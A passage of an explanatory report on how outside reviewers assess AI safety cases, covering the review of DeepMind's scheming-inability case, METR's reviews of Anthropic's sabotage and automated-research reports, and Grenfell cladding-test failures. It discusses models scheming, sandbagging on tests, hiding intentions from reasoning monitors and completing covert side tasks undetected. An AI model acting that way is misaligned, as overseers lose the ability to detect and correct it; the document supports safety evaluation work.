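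Bloomfield thinks that safety cases are already becoming detached from understanding, and that automation could make this worse. AI tools can now help produce assurance documents faster and make them look more consistent. This could produce a polished case that nobody fully understands, including the people responsible for it. He suggests judging the tools by how they affect people's understanding as well as by how much time they save.

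Bloomfield also proposes two additions to a safety case. In an "Understanding Basis", the people involved would explain why they understand the system well enough for the decision they have to make. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", each of them would describe their own understanding of the system so that others could challenge it. The proposal is at an early stage, and he offers only initial ideas for testing it. A director reviewing the case about X could copy most of their statement from the case, so somebody would still have to question the director.

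## What reviewers could and could not judge from a published safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time. Almost a year later, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published an outside review of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had the published argument, its sources and almost no contact with the company, so their review is a good test of how much expert readers can judge from a document alone.

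### Google DeepMind's argument

The safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) deals with scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims were wrong. They don't try to prove that it has the right aims, which would be much harder.

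The argument has two branches, one about what severe harm requires and one about what the model lacks:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here means avoiding overseers' notice as skillfully as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness means working out and using facts about oneself and one's surroundings, and the argument requires only a "basic" level of it.

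Phuong and colleagues compare the model to an employee to support their claim that it would need stealth. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They appeal to expert consensus to support their claim that the model would need situational awareness.

The claim that the model lacks one of these abilities relies on five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, if an overseer doesn't catch it. In many of the others, it has to notice that a setting on its own computer is holding it back and change that setting. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two of the five stealth tests and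 two of the eleven situational awareness tests.

### Six people and four person-months

The review team had six members, who each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Together they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. Mary Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR had much more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

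The reviewers used Assurance 2.0. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Together they then checked what the case covered, wrote their own description of the system, and worked out how a model used inside Google might cause severe harm. Two of them went through every step looking for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also checked citations, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's confirmation bias.

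The team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the eventual findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more problems straight away. Six similar experts might therefore have found much the same problems without the method, so the review can't show how much it added. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the method worked well, but Bloomfield helped invent it.

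The team never had time to develop some other points from the first reading. One was that the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it partly or some of the time.

### Checking what severe harm requires

The comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change, without anyone needing to hide anything.

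Both incidents were accidents, so they don't directly show how much stealth a saboteur would need to make a harmful change look innocent. But if careful companies can approve a disastrous change by mistake, getting one approved on purpose may take much less skill than the best humans have.

The safety case diagram labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They call this an intuitive analogy and argue in one of their counter-cases that it is weak. A model can work faster than people can review its work, and many copies may share the same fault. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

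The appeal to expert consensus had a similar problem. Phuong and colleagues cite two works to show that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. One, by Cotra, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. This supports the idea that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but Cotra does not say how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers reward it. The safety case does not mention these failures. A reviewer would have had to read the cited works, which are public, to discover this.

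The reviewers also asked whether something else could make up for a missing ability. A model with little situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, in files it can open or in a memory of earlier sessions. A model might also get past the monitors through a series of harmless-looking actions that each require little stealth. The reviewers therefore want the company to show that the model lacks both situational awareness and stealth.

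It would be much harder to support the claim that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness than the claim that it lacks at least one of them. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 98 per cent, but the chance that it lacks both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

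Some of the routes to harm that the reviewers worked out involved no scheming. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to a live system. The agent changes a setting, a colleague approves the change, and the system later fails under normal load, taking down cloud services that payment companies, airlines and hospitals use. The reviewers thought this moderately plausible without further safeguards, though they based their estimate on discussion, not data.

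Whether an accident like this counts against the safety case depends on which version of the claim a reader uses. In the text, Phuong and colleagues mostly limit the claim to severe harm through scheming, and their abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. Their diagram claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without "almost" or any mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that the company had chosen the broad version on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They presumably learned this from Phuong. A reader with only the document could easily have mistaken the difference for careless drafting.

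The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which came from Google DeepMind's own paper. For example, Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that a model might act too fast for its overseers, that they had few human scores to compare it with, and that it might have been sandbagging. They call these doubts important but still expect the safety case to hold in the near future. They do not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it is acceptable, so the reviewers could see the company's concerns but not why it decided they didn't change the conclusion.

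### How much the test results supported

The reviewers used the comparison behind Bloomfield and Rushby's formula to weigh the evidence for each claim about the tests. They gave their answers in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and because many of the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate | Some involve covering up evidence or evading a monitor |
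| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate | It did poorly on the most relevant ones |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak | Tools and other software might add to its abilities in real use |
| A model that fails the situational-awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak | The tests cover only a small part of that ability |
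| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational-awareness tests | Moderate | It failed most of them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak | It might gain some from instructions, memory or repeated use |

The results therefore moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. The safety case depends on the second claim.

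In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

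The score of two out of five for stealth was misleading in a different way. The reviewers found two tests especially informative, one in which the model has to cover its tracks and another in which it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. Google reports that it did about as well as humans on two others, with success rates of roughly 45 and 35 per cent. The reviewers thought these two showed little about stealth, partly because a model might succeed at them through persuasion or because the overseer was weak. Someone who knew only the total score might have worried about the wrong results, or been too reassured by the three failures.

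Sandbagging, where a model fails tests on purpose, could undermine all of these results, and the reviewers found no measures against it. Google describes spot checks on a sample of the stealth and situational-awareness tests, which confirmed that prompts and outputs had the right format. These checks could catch a broken test but not sandbagging.

In a counter-case about the tests, the reviewers go further and apply Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that tests alone can never provide enough assurance when failure would be catastrophic. Few AI safety documents could meet that standard. Whether this safety case should have to meet it depends on how much damage the model could do where people were using it, which the reviewers could not find out.

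### What the document did not define

Phuong and colleagues write about "internal deployment" without saying who would use the model. They could mean the staff of Google DeepMind, a single research organisation, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run software that billions of people use. The reviewers also found no details of what the model could access, how independently it could act, or who would check its work and be able to stop it.

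The reviewers also could not tell whether the system in the claim was the model alone or included the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. They drew up their own description of the system with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results. The published tests mainly examined one component, the language model. A reader who expected the tests to cover the whole system would have had far too much confidence in them.

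The safety case doesn't define "severe harm" either. In another paper, researchers at Google DeepMind describe severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more specific definition, so they set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They based it partly on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance.

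The CrowdStrike outage, one of the reviewers' best-known counter-examples, is severe by the definition they chose, but Knight Capital's loss, another, was less than half their threshold. Even the CrowdStrike outage might not be severe enough to refute the premise about human oversight under Google DeepMind's vaguer description. The reviewers could show that the premise had little evidence behind it, but not that it was false in the sense the company intended.

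### A research paper or a release document?

The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had informed a decision to release the model. They thought of fourteen possible purposes for publishing it, including supporting such a decision, encouraging other researchers and heading off regulation. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. Google DeepMind could object that this was unfair if the safety case was only research.

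Some evidence supports that defence. The diagram refers to "AI model X" and "deployment Y", as a template for future cases would. Google had released the model in March 2025, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), two months before the paper came out. In the May version of the model card, Google says it updated its results using new versions of the tests, so whoever approved the March release can't have relied on exactly these results. The card cites the paper as the source of the tests and does not mention a safety case.

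The reviewers found another clue in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, which describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. But they read version 3.0, which the version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates to September 2025. The paper came out four months earlier, in May, when version 2.0 was in force, so the later policy is only weak evidence of what the company intended at the time.

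However, Google used the same tests in a model card, citing the model's poor performance on them as its reason for concluding that the model had not reached a critical level of ability to undermine human control. In the card, Google describes stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds less demanding than the stealth of the most skilled humans. Google also states that its Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, but not whether the council saw the argument that Phuong and colleagues later published. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) instead names a Launch Review forum as the body that approves models. An outsider could identify the decision-makers from these documents without learning what persuaded them.

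The research defence works better against some of the criticisms than others. In their last counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls updates, protects its tests from interference and trains its safety staff. That is a reasonable demand before a high-risk deployment, but a strange one to make of a research paper. The objections to the citations and the narrow tests apply either way, because researchers also have to support their claims. The objection to the narrow tests matters more because Google used the tests in its model card.

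Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the gaps as typical of the field, and they praise Google DeepMind for publishing its tests and for setting out its argument and doubts more clearly than most developers do. The company does not appear to have published a reply, and the review includes no comments from it on the draft, so readers can't tell whether it accepts the objections or has unpublished answers to them.

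The review also came too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues expected their case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but the review appeared after eleven months. By February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), that newer model was the company's most advanced. Some of the review's criticisms will stay relevant longer than its verdict, because nine tests that all involve configuration files would be narrow evidence about any model.

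### Understanding through doing the analysis

The reviewers say doing some of the analysis themselves took a lot of time but gave them a deeper understanding. They recommend that reviewers work out how harm could occur, how serious the risk is and how strong the evidence is before looking at the developer's answers. Doing this separately and then comparing conclusions makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same thing.

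The reviewers' own impression of their understanding isn't strong evidence, given the illusion of explanatory depth. What they wrote is more convincing, because they could explain why giving the model a memory might undermine the conclusion even if its test scores stayed the same, and why the model would need less stealth under weaker oversight. This is the kind of understanding Daniel had of stage four. The two members who weighed the evidence found the final ratings "not directly useful", so they seem to have learned more from the weighing than from its results.

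Few other readers will spend four person-months on a safety case. The reviewers warn policymakers that having a safety case does not ensure that the people responsible understand the risks. An executive could see "expert consensus" under a claim and approve the diagram without knowing that the cited experts had not agreed on how much situational awareness was dangerous. The reviewers therefore want evidence that an organisation uses its safety case to understand the risks, not just to satisfy a requirement.

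Much of what the reviewers ask of developers would fit in a few pages. They think a developer should state which decision the case supports, what system and users it covers, what its terms mean, which parts the developer considers weakest, what evidence would overturn the conclusion and what changes would make the case expire. A developer that has to keep some evidence confidential should say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. The reviewers also think a safety case for deployment should list the organisation as its author, because named employees may take criticism personally.

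The reviewers also ask for access to more than the text. Ideally, reviewers would run tests themselves and read transcripts, or at least see sample logs, monitor outputs and near misses. They say that if they had been able to talk to Google DeepMind throughout, they could have rejected the case early because of problems they had already found, and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks. Instead, they spent much of their time constructing those descriptions themselves.

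## What changed when reviewers could question the authors

METR had much of the access that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted. Between August 2025 and spring 2026, it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments, each time reading unpublished material and asking the company questions. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three cases, though it found the evidence less convincing in the last one. METR tries to indicate where it relied on private information, so its reviews help separate objections that a careful reader could have raised from those that depended on Anthropic's answers.

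| Anthropic's document | What METR had besides the public text | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Drafts, redacted passages, a checklist, written and spoken answers, one structured interview | The risk is low, and the evidence is mostly adequate |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions | The risk is very low, but several supporting claims are weak |
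| Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | A private supplement, the questions in a staff survey, and further answers | The risk is very low, but the report does not establish this |

### The assurance checklist and a mistaken answer

Anthropic (2025) wrote the pilot report as practice for a document that its safety policy will require for more capable models. The report covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might plant a weakness in the company's code or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

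The argument about hidden reasoning relies partly on the text a model writes while it works through a problem, which monitors can search for signs of bad intentions. But if the developer penalises the model during training whenever this text mentions cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop mentioning it. A monitor reading the text could not tell which had happened. Anyone who relies on the written reasoning therefore needs to know how much of this training pressure the developer applied.

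A small METR team received a draft on 20 August 2025 and could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, the team also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny in writing with a brief explanation. METR had used a similar one with OpenAI for GPT-5. The ten assumptions included these:

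- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds.
- The model had received no direct penalties for writing about scheming, deception or cheating in its reasoning.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
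- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

A developer could leave most of these out of a report without anyone noticing. A written answer commits the developer to a position, and METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

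Anthropic was too confident in one answer, which indicated that the training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the revised report, Anthropic says its training "did apply some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions. It also says it has moved away from such pressure in newer models, and that working with METR helped speed up some changes in its practices.

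Even an expert reader could not have found this mistake in the draft, because the people answering for Anthropic apparently did not know about it. The checklist alone would have left METR with a written assurance that was probably false. METR found the problem by asking a follow-up question. Anthropic gave the details only to METR, which calls the extent "limited", so the public knows that the pressure existed but not how strong it was.

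METR also asked about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a deceptive persona that early versions of the model sometimes adopted, the amount of computation behind Opus 4, and any whistleblowing about the report. Anthropic responded to every question, but METR had few ways to check the answers. It could not directly verify the estimates of computation. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched the company's. By the time of publication it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. That interview might have exposed a false answer on something this employee knew about, but it provides little evidence about the other answers.

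METR calls an issue "significant" if it casts meaningful doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The difference isn't the number of problems Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the final list were new and Anthropic also addressed points METR had raised only in conversation. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's own account of the exercise, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) largely agree with METR's review but don't endorse every concern in it. They think more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

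### Objections that needed only the text

METR cites an unpublished answer in only one of the twelve remaining issues in its pilot review, and that issue is part of its main disagreement with the report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could deceive its testers only by devising a strategy without writing any of it down, and that it probably couldn't do this. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy. Training could leave it with a habit of not mentioning bad motives, especially if there had been pressure on its reasoning. It might also recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing.

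Anthropic's claim covers only "complex" tasks, and keeping quiet about a motive may be a simple task, so a reader could have raised the core of this objection from the report alone. The private answer about training pressure made the objection more worrying. METR still thought such hidden misalignment was unlikely in Opus 4, because of METR's experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

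The same pattern appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version of the Claude Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February 2026. The review lists 23 open issues, eight of them significant. Only three of the 23 directly cite private correspondence, and most of the others are criticisms of reasoning that anyone can read.

| METR's objection | Review | What a reader needed to make it |
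|---|---|---|
| A model that is easy to trick with malicious prompts may still be reliable at complex tasks | Pilot | The report |
| A misaligned model could gain from hiding its abilities while it waits for a better opportunity | Pilot | The report |
| Anthropic never states how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals | Opus 4.6 | The report |
| The conclusion should depend on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, as it did in the pilot | Opus 4.6 | Both of Anthropic's reports |
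| "0 of 16" staff overstates a survey in which five people first answered differently | Opus 4.6 | The report and the system card |
| The model might evade monitors when its written reasoning is switched off | Opus 4.6 | METR's unpublished tests of an earlier model |
| Opus 4.6 differs too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be strong reassurance | Opus 4.6 | Private details of the training, and METR's own tests |

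A reader could raise several of these objections only by comparing documents. For example, the pilot report included the assumption about other AI developers, but nothing in the Opus 4.6 report a few months later would have alerted a reader to it.

An ordinary reader would not have found all of this. METR's staff had tested several Claude models and knew what to look for. The published pilot report already contained Anthropic's corrections, so its public readers started with a better document than METR did. A list of remaining objections also leaves out most of the doubts Anthropic had answered.

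### Answers that stayed in private correspondence

In its Opus 4.6 review, METR marks the points that Anthropic's private answers settled. METR dropped three objections and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor. A reader could have raised at least some of these doubts but could not have resolved them. For example, METR had suggested that Anthropic could check whether the model writes about its decision to cheat when it faces an impossible task. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR dropped the point, but the report did not include that reply.

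METR downgraded its objection about the training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had scanned them for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, and that people had then done a basic check of these and found that they did not seem more worrying than the rest. Someone who knew only about the scan would probably have assumed it was complete, and someone who also knew about the 4 per cent but not the check might have been too alarmed.

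Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. In another private answer to METR, it disclosed that the experiments had methodological faults and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

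Without that correspondence, a reader could at most have noticed that the results were odd. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* calls this test's results suspicious because the model had improved at hiding the side task in its written reasoning but did worse in two other conditions. Its author ruled out refusals as the cause and thought sandbagging very unlikely, but did not identify a flaw in the experiment. The odd results may be unrelated to the faults that Anthropic described to METR, and readers can't check because METR's review does not say what those faults were.

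Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's questions and draft review. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 3 March version, no longer lists two significant and six minor issues. Six significant issues remain, three of which concern the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR was still uncertain whether that claim was true. It wanted to know how often the model recognised artificial test scenarios and how this affected its behaviour. Anthropic could not settle that by explaining its existing evidence more fully, because it would require new experiments.

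METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, since that was the version METR first received. The later review lists the removed issues in an appendix, so someone who read only its summary and ratings could miss how much the report improved in response to METR.

### A survey of sixteen people

METR's third review covers the risk that a model could do research and development on its own, which might speed up dangerous progress in AI or other fields. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether, within three months, modest improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software could enable it to replace an entry-level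 Anthropic researcher.

Anthropic's report states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The system card adds that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

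METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand. If everybody ticked it, Anthropic would know that nobody considered the replacement more likely than not, but not that everybody thought the chance was "very low". METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

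The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title named the risk level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and its introduction told employees that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers this framing a minor problem, but nobody could have noticed it from a summary of the results.

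METR also objects to how Anthropic followed up. The company sent direct messages to people whose answers implied a higher risk, asking them to clarify. Even if nobody pressed them, this could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. Someone who had misunderstood the question and ticked the lowest box would have had no similar reason to reconsider. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

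One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR would have written that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up. The difference matters because the missing answer came from one of the few people whose first response had been worrying.

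METR had missed this in its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which relied on the same survey. That review criticised Anthropic's summary but accepted that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones, although METR had been able to question Anthropic for weeks. METR learned about the missing answer only in its third review, for which Anthropic provided the questions and details of the follow-up.

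METR could have raised two of its other objections without private information. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for research in other fields, but did not explicitly argue that dangerous automation would come to AI research first. It also treated the lack of *full* automation as enough to make the risk low. Progress could still accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

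METR (2026) writes that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the original report. Private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used the model, helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and the public's months of using Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research.

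Much of that outside evidence is available to anyone, so a member of the public could have reached METR's conclusion for partly the same reasons. But it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release. It will also be less informative about a more capable successor. METR says that without this evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues "critical" if the answers had not been good enough. A reader who sees only "significant" issues might therefore think that Anthropic's own evidence was stronger than METR found it.

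METR again published two versions of its review. The original discusses the missing answer, but the updated one covers it only in its appendix because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

### What METR checked about the redactions

Anthropic removed some passages from the public pilot report and asked METR to judge whether the cuts were reasonable. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements. The cuts were small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers can be fairly sure that the surrounding text has no hidden cuts.

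METR found only one group of redactions material to its assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to earlier models for experience with them to be reassuring. To support this, it gave METR details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the computation that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. METR agreed that this information should stay private but recommended that Anthropic tell readers it existed. The public report now mentions that METR received the estimate. Readers can work out that a much larger increase would weaken the comparison with earlier models, but they have to trust METR's judgment that the figure was acceptable.

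The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought some of the information in one of them could be made public with little downside. It also thought Anthropic should have cited operational security, as well as public safety, as a reason for another. It found that none of the redacted information would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

These checks cover only words that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not facts that it never put in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed in correspondence, including the faults in the side-task experiments and the incomplete scan. The section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence but had no redactions for METR to comment on. A reader who sees that METR approved the redactions might wrongly conclude that nothing important is missing.

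### What the public has to take from METR

METR's agreement with Anthropic forbids it from revealing confidential information. METR published the assumptions in the assurance checklist that Anthropic completed, but not the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. METR also reworded one minor objection in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information, but readers can't check that claim.

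Anthropic also had some power over what METR published. It checked the pilot review for confidential material before publication and requested no changes. METR discloses that, for both reviews in 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication as well as a right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic did not veto either review. But if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared, though they would not have known why. METR wants companies in future reviews to have the right to redact but not to veto.

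The interview arrangements had a similar weakness. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. Volunteers may be unusually satisfied with the company or unusually critical of it, and an employee with something awkward to report has a reason not to come forward. METR does not say whether its one interviewee was a volunteer. It would have had to choose and interview a larger group itself to learn much about how common any disagreement was.

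METR's judgment deserves some weight because it published objections that embarrassed Anthropic, admitted which answers it could not verify, and released its reviews of the original reports alongside its more favorable reviews of the revised ones. But METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for this kind of access and could lose it. A reader who accepts that the risk is low just because METR agreed is trusting METR instead of Anthropic. A reader who studies the reviews closely can do better, because METR often explains which evidence would change its view. For automated research, a credible report of Opus 4.6 taking over a field of research would remove one of METR's main reasons for agreeing.

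METR has since tried other arrangements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed risks at four AI companies. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had "no editorial control", according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the problem again. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic describes some simple ways to disable its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. Publishing these weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but public readers can't judge how much protection the monitoring provides without knowing what they are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested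 an external review of the report but had not when the blogger thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

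## Cases where the document and the process came apart

METR found the mistake about Opus 4's training by asking a follow-up question while Anthropic's report was still a draft. In the cases below, people relied on a document before learning that it did not match the process behind it. Sometimes the testers had examined something other than the product, relied on a condition that was false, or used a faulty test. In one case the writers assumed the conclusion from the start, and in another the system changed after the assessment. Several cases come from building and aviation, where official investigators later collected the internal documents.

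### Tests of something other than the product supplied

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread so fast mainly because the tower was clad in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. The French company Arconic made the panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. In *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its final report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined what Arconic knew about the panels and what it told buyers.

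A senior employee later defended the panels by citing tests of two related products. Reynobond 160 PE had achieved Class 0, a British rating for materials whose surface does little to spread a fire, in 1997. Reynobond 33 PE met the requirements for the same rating in 2006. The Inquiry found that neither result applied to Reynobond 55 PE. The 160 had a different kind of polyethylene in its core and different coatings, and nobody at Arconic could explain how the company had applied the results for the 33 to the 55.

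Arconic also had results for the product used on Grenfell Tower, Reynobond 55 PE, which a French test centre burned in December 2004 in both of the forms that builders use. Builders can rivet flat panels to a frame, or fold the panels into shallow trays called cassettes and hang them on hidden rails. The cassettes performed far worse than the riveted panels, and the tower had cassettes. In 2014, Arconic sent the cladding contractor a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, to support using the panels on the tower. The certificate did not warn readers about the cassettes.

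Someone with only the certificate could hardly have noticed. A reader of the 1997 test report had a better chance, because the laboratory had written that its results applied only to the specimens it tested. In July 2006 Colin Southgate, Arconic's sales representative in Britain, warned senior colleagues by email that the 1997 certificate did not cover the panels they were selling. He admitted that the company had been giving customers certificates for other products to see if that would keep them happy.

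The public learned of this only after the fire. Arconic argued that French law stopped it from handing over many relevant documents, and three current or former employees refused to give evidence. The police obtained documents from the company's offices in France through European Investigation Orders and passed them to the Inquiry.

Celotex, which made most of Grenfell Tower's insulation, had a report of a fire test on a wall containing the same product. But Celotex had added fire-resisting boards to help the wall pass, and the report did not mention them. Jonathan Roper, a former employee, told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he had helped manipulate the test, according to Inside Housing. He also accepted that putting a misleading claim about tall buildings into an official-looking certificate was "intentional, deliberate and dishonest". The building control officer who approved the tower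 said he had seen that certificate.

Readers could not have learned about the boards from the report, but anyone watching workers build the test wall could have seen them. Celotex states in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* that its review after the fire uncovered information its management had not known. If that is true, the company's managers were relying on the same misleading documents as its customers.

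Kingspan, another insulation maker, changed the composition of its K15 board in 2006 but continued for years to rely on a 2005 fire test of a wall containing the old version. Customers could not have learned from the test report that the version tested was no longer sold.

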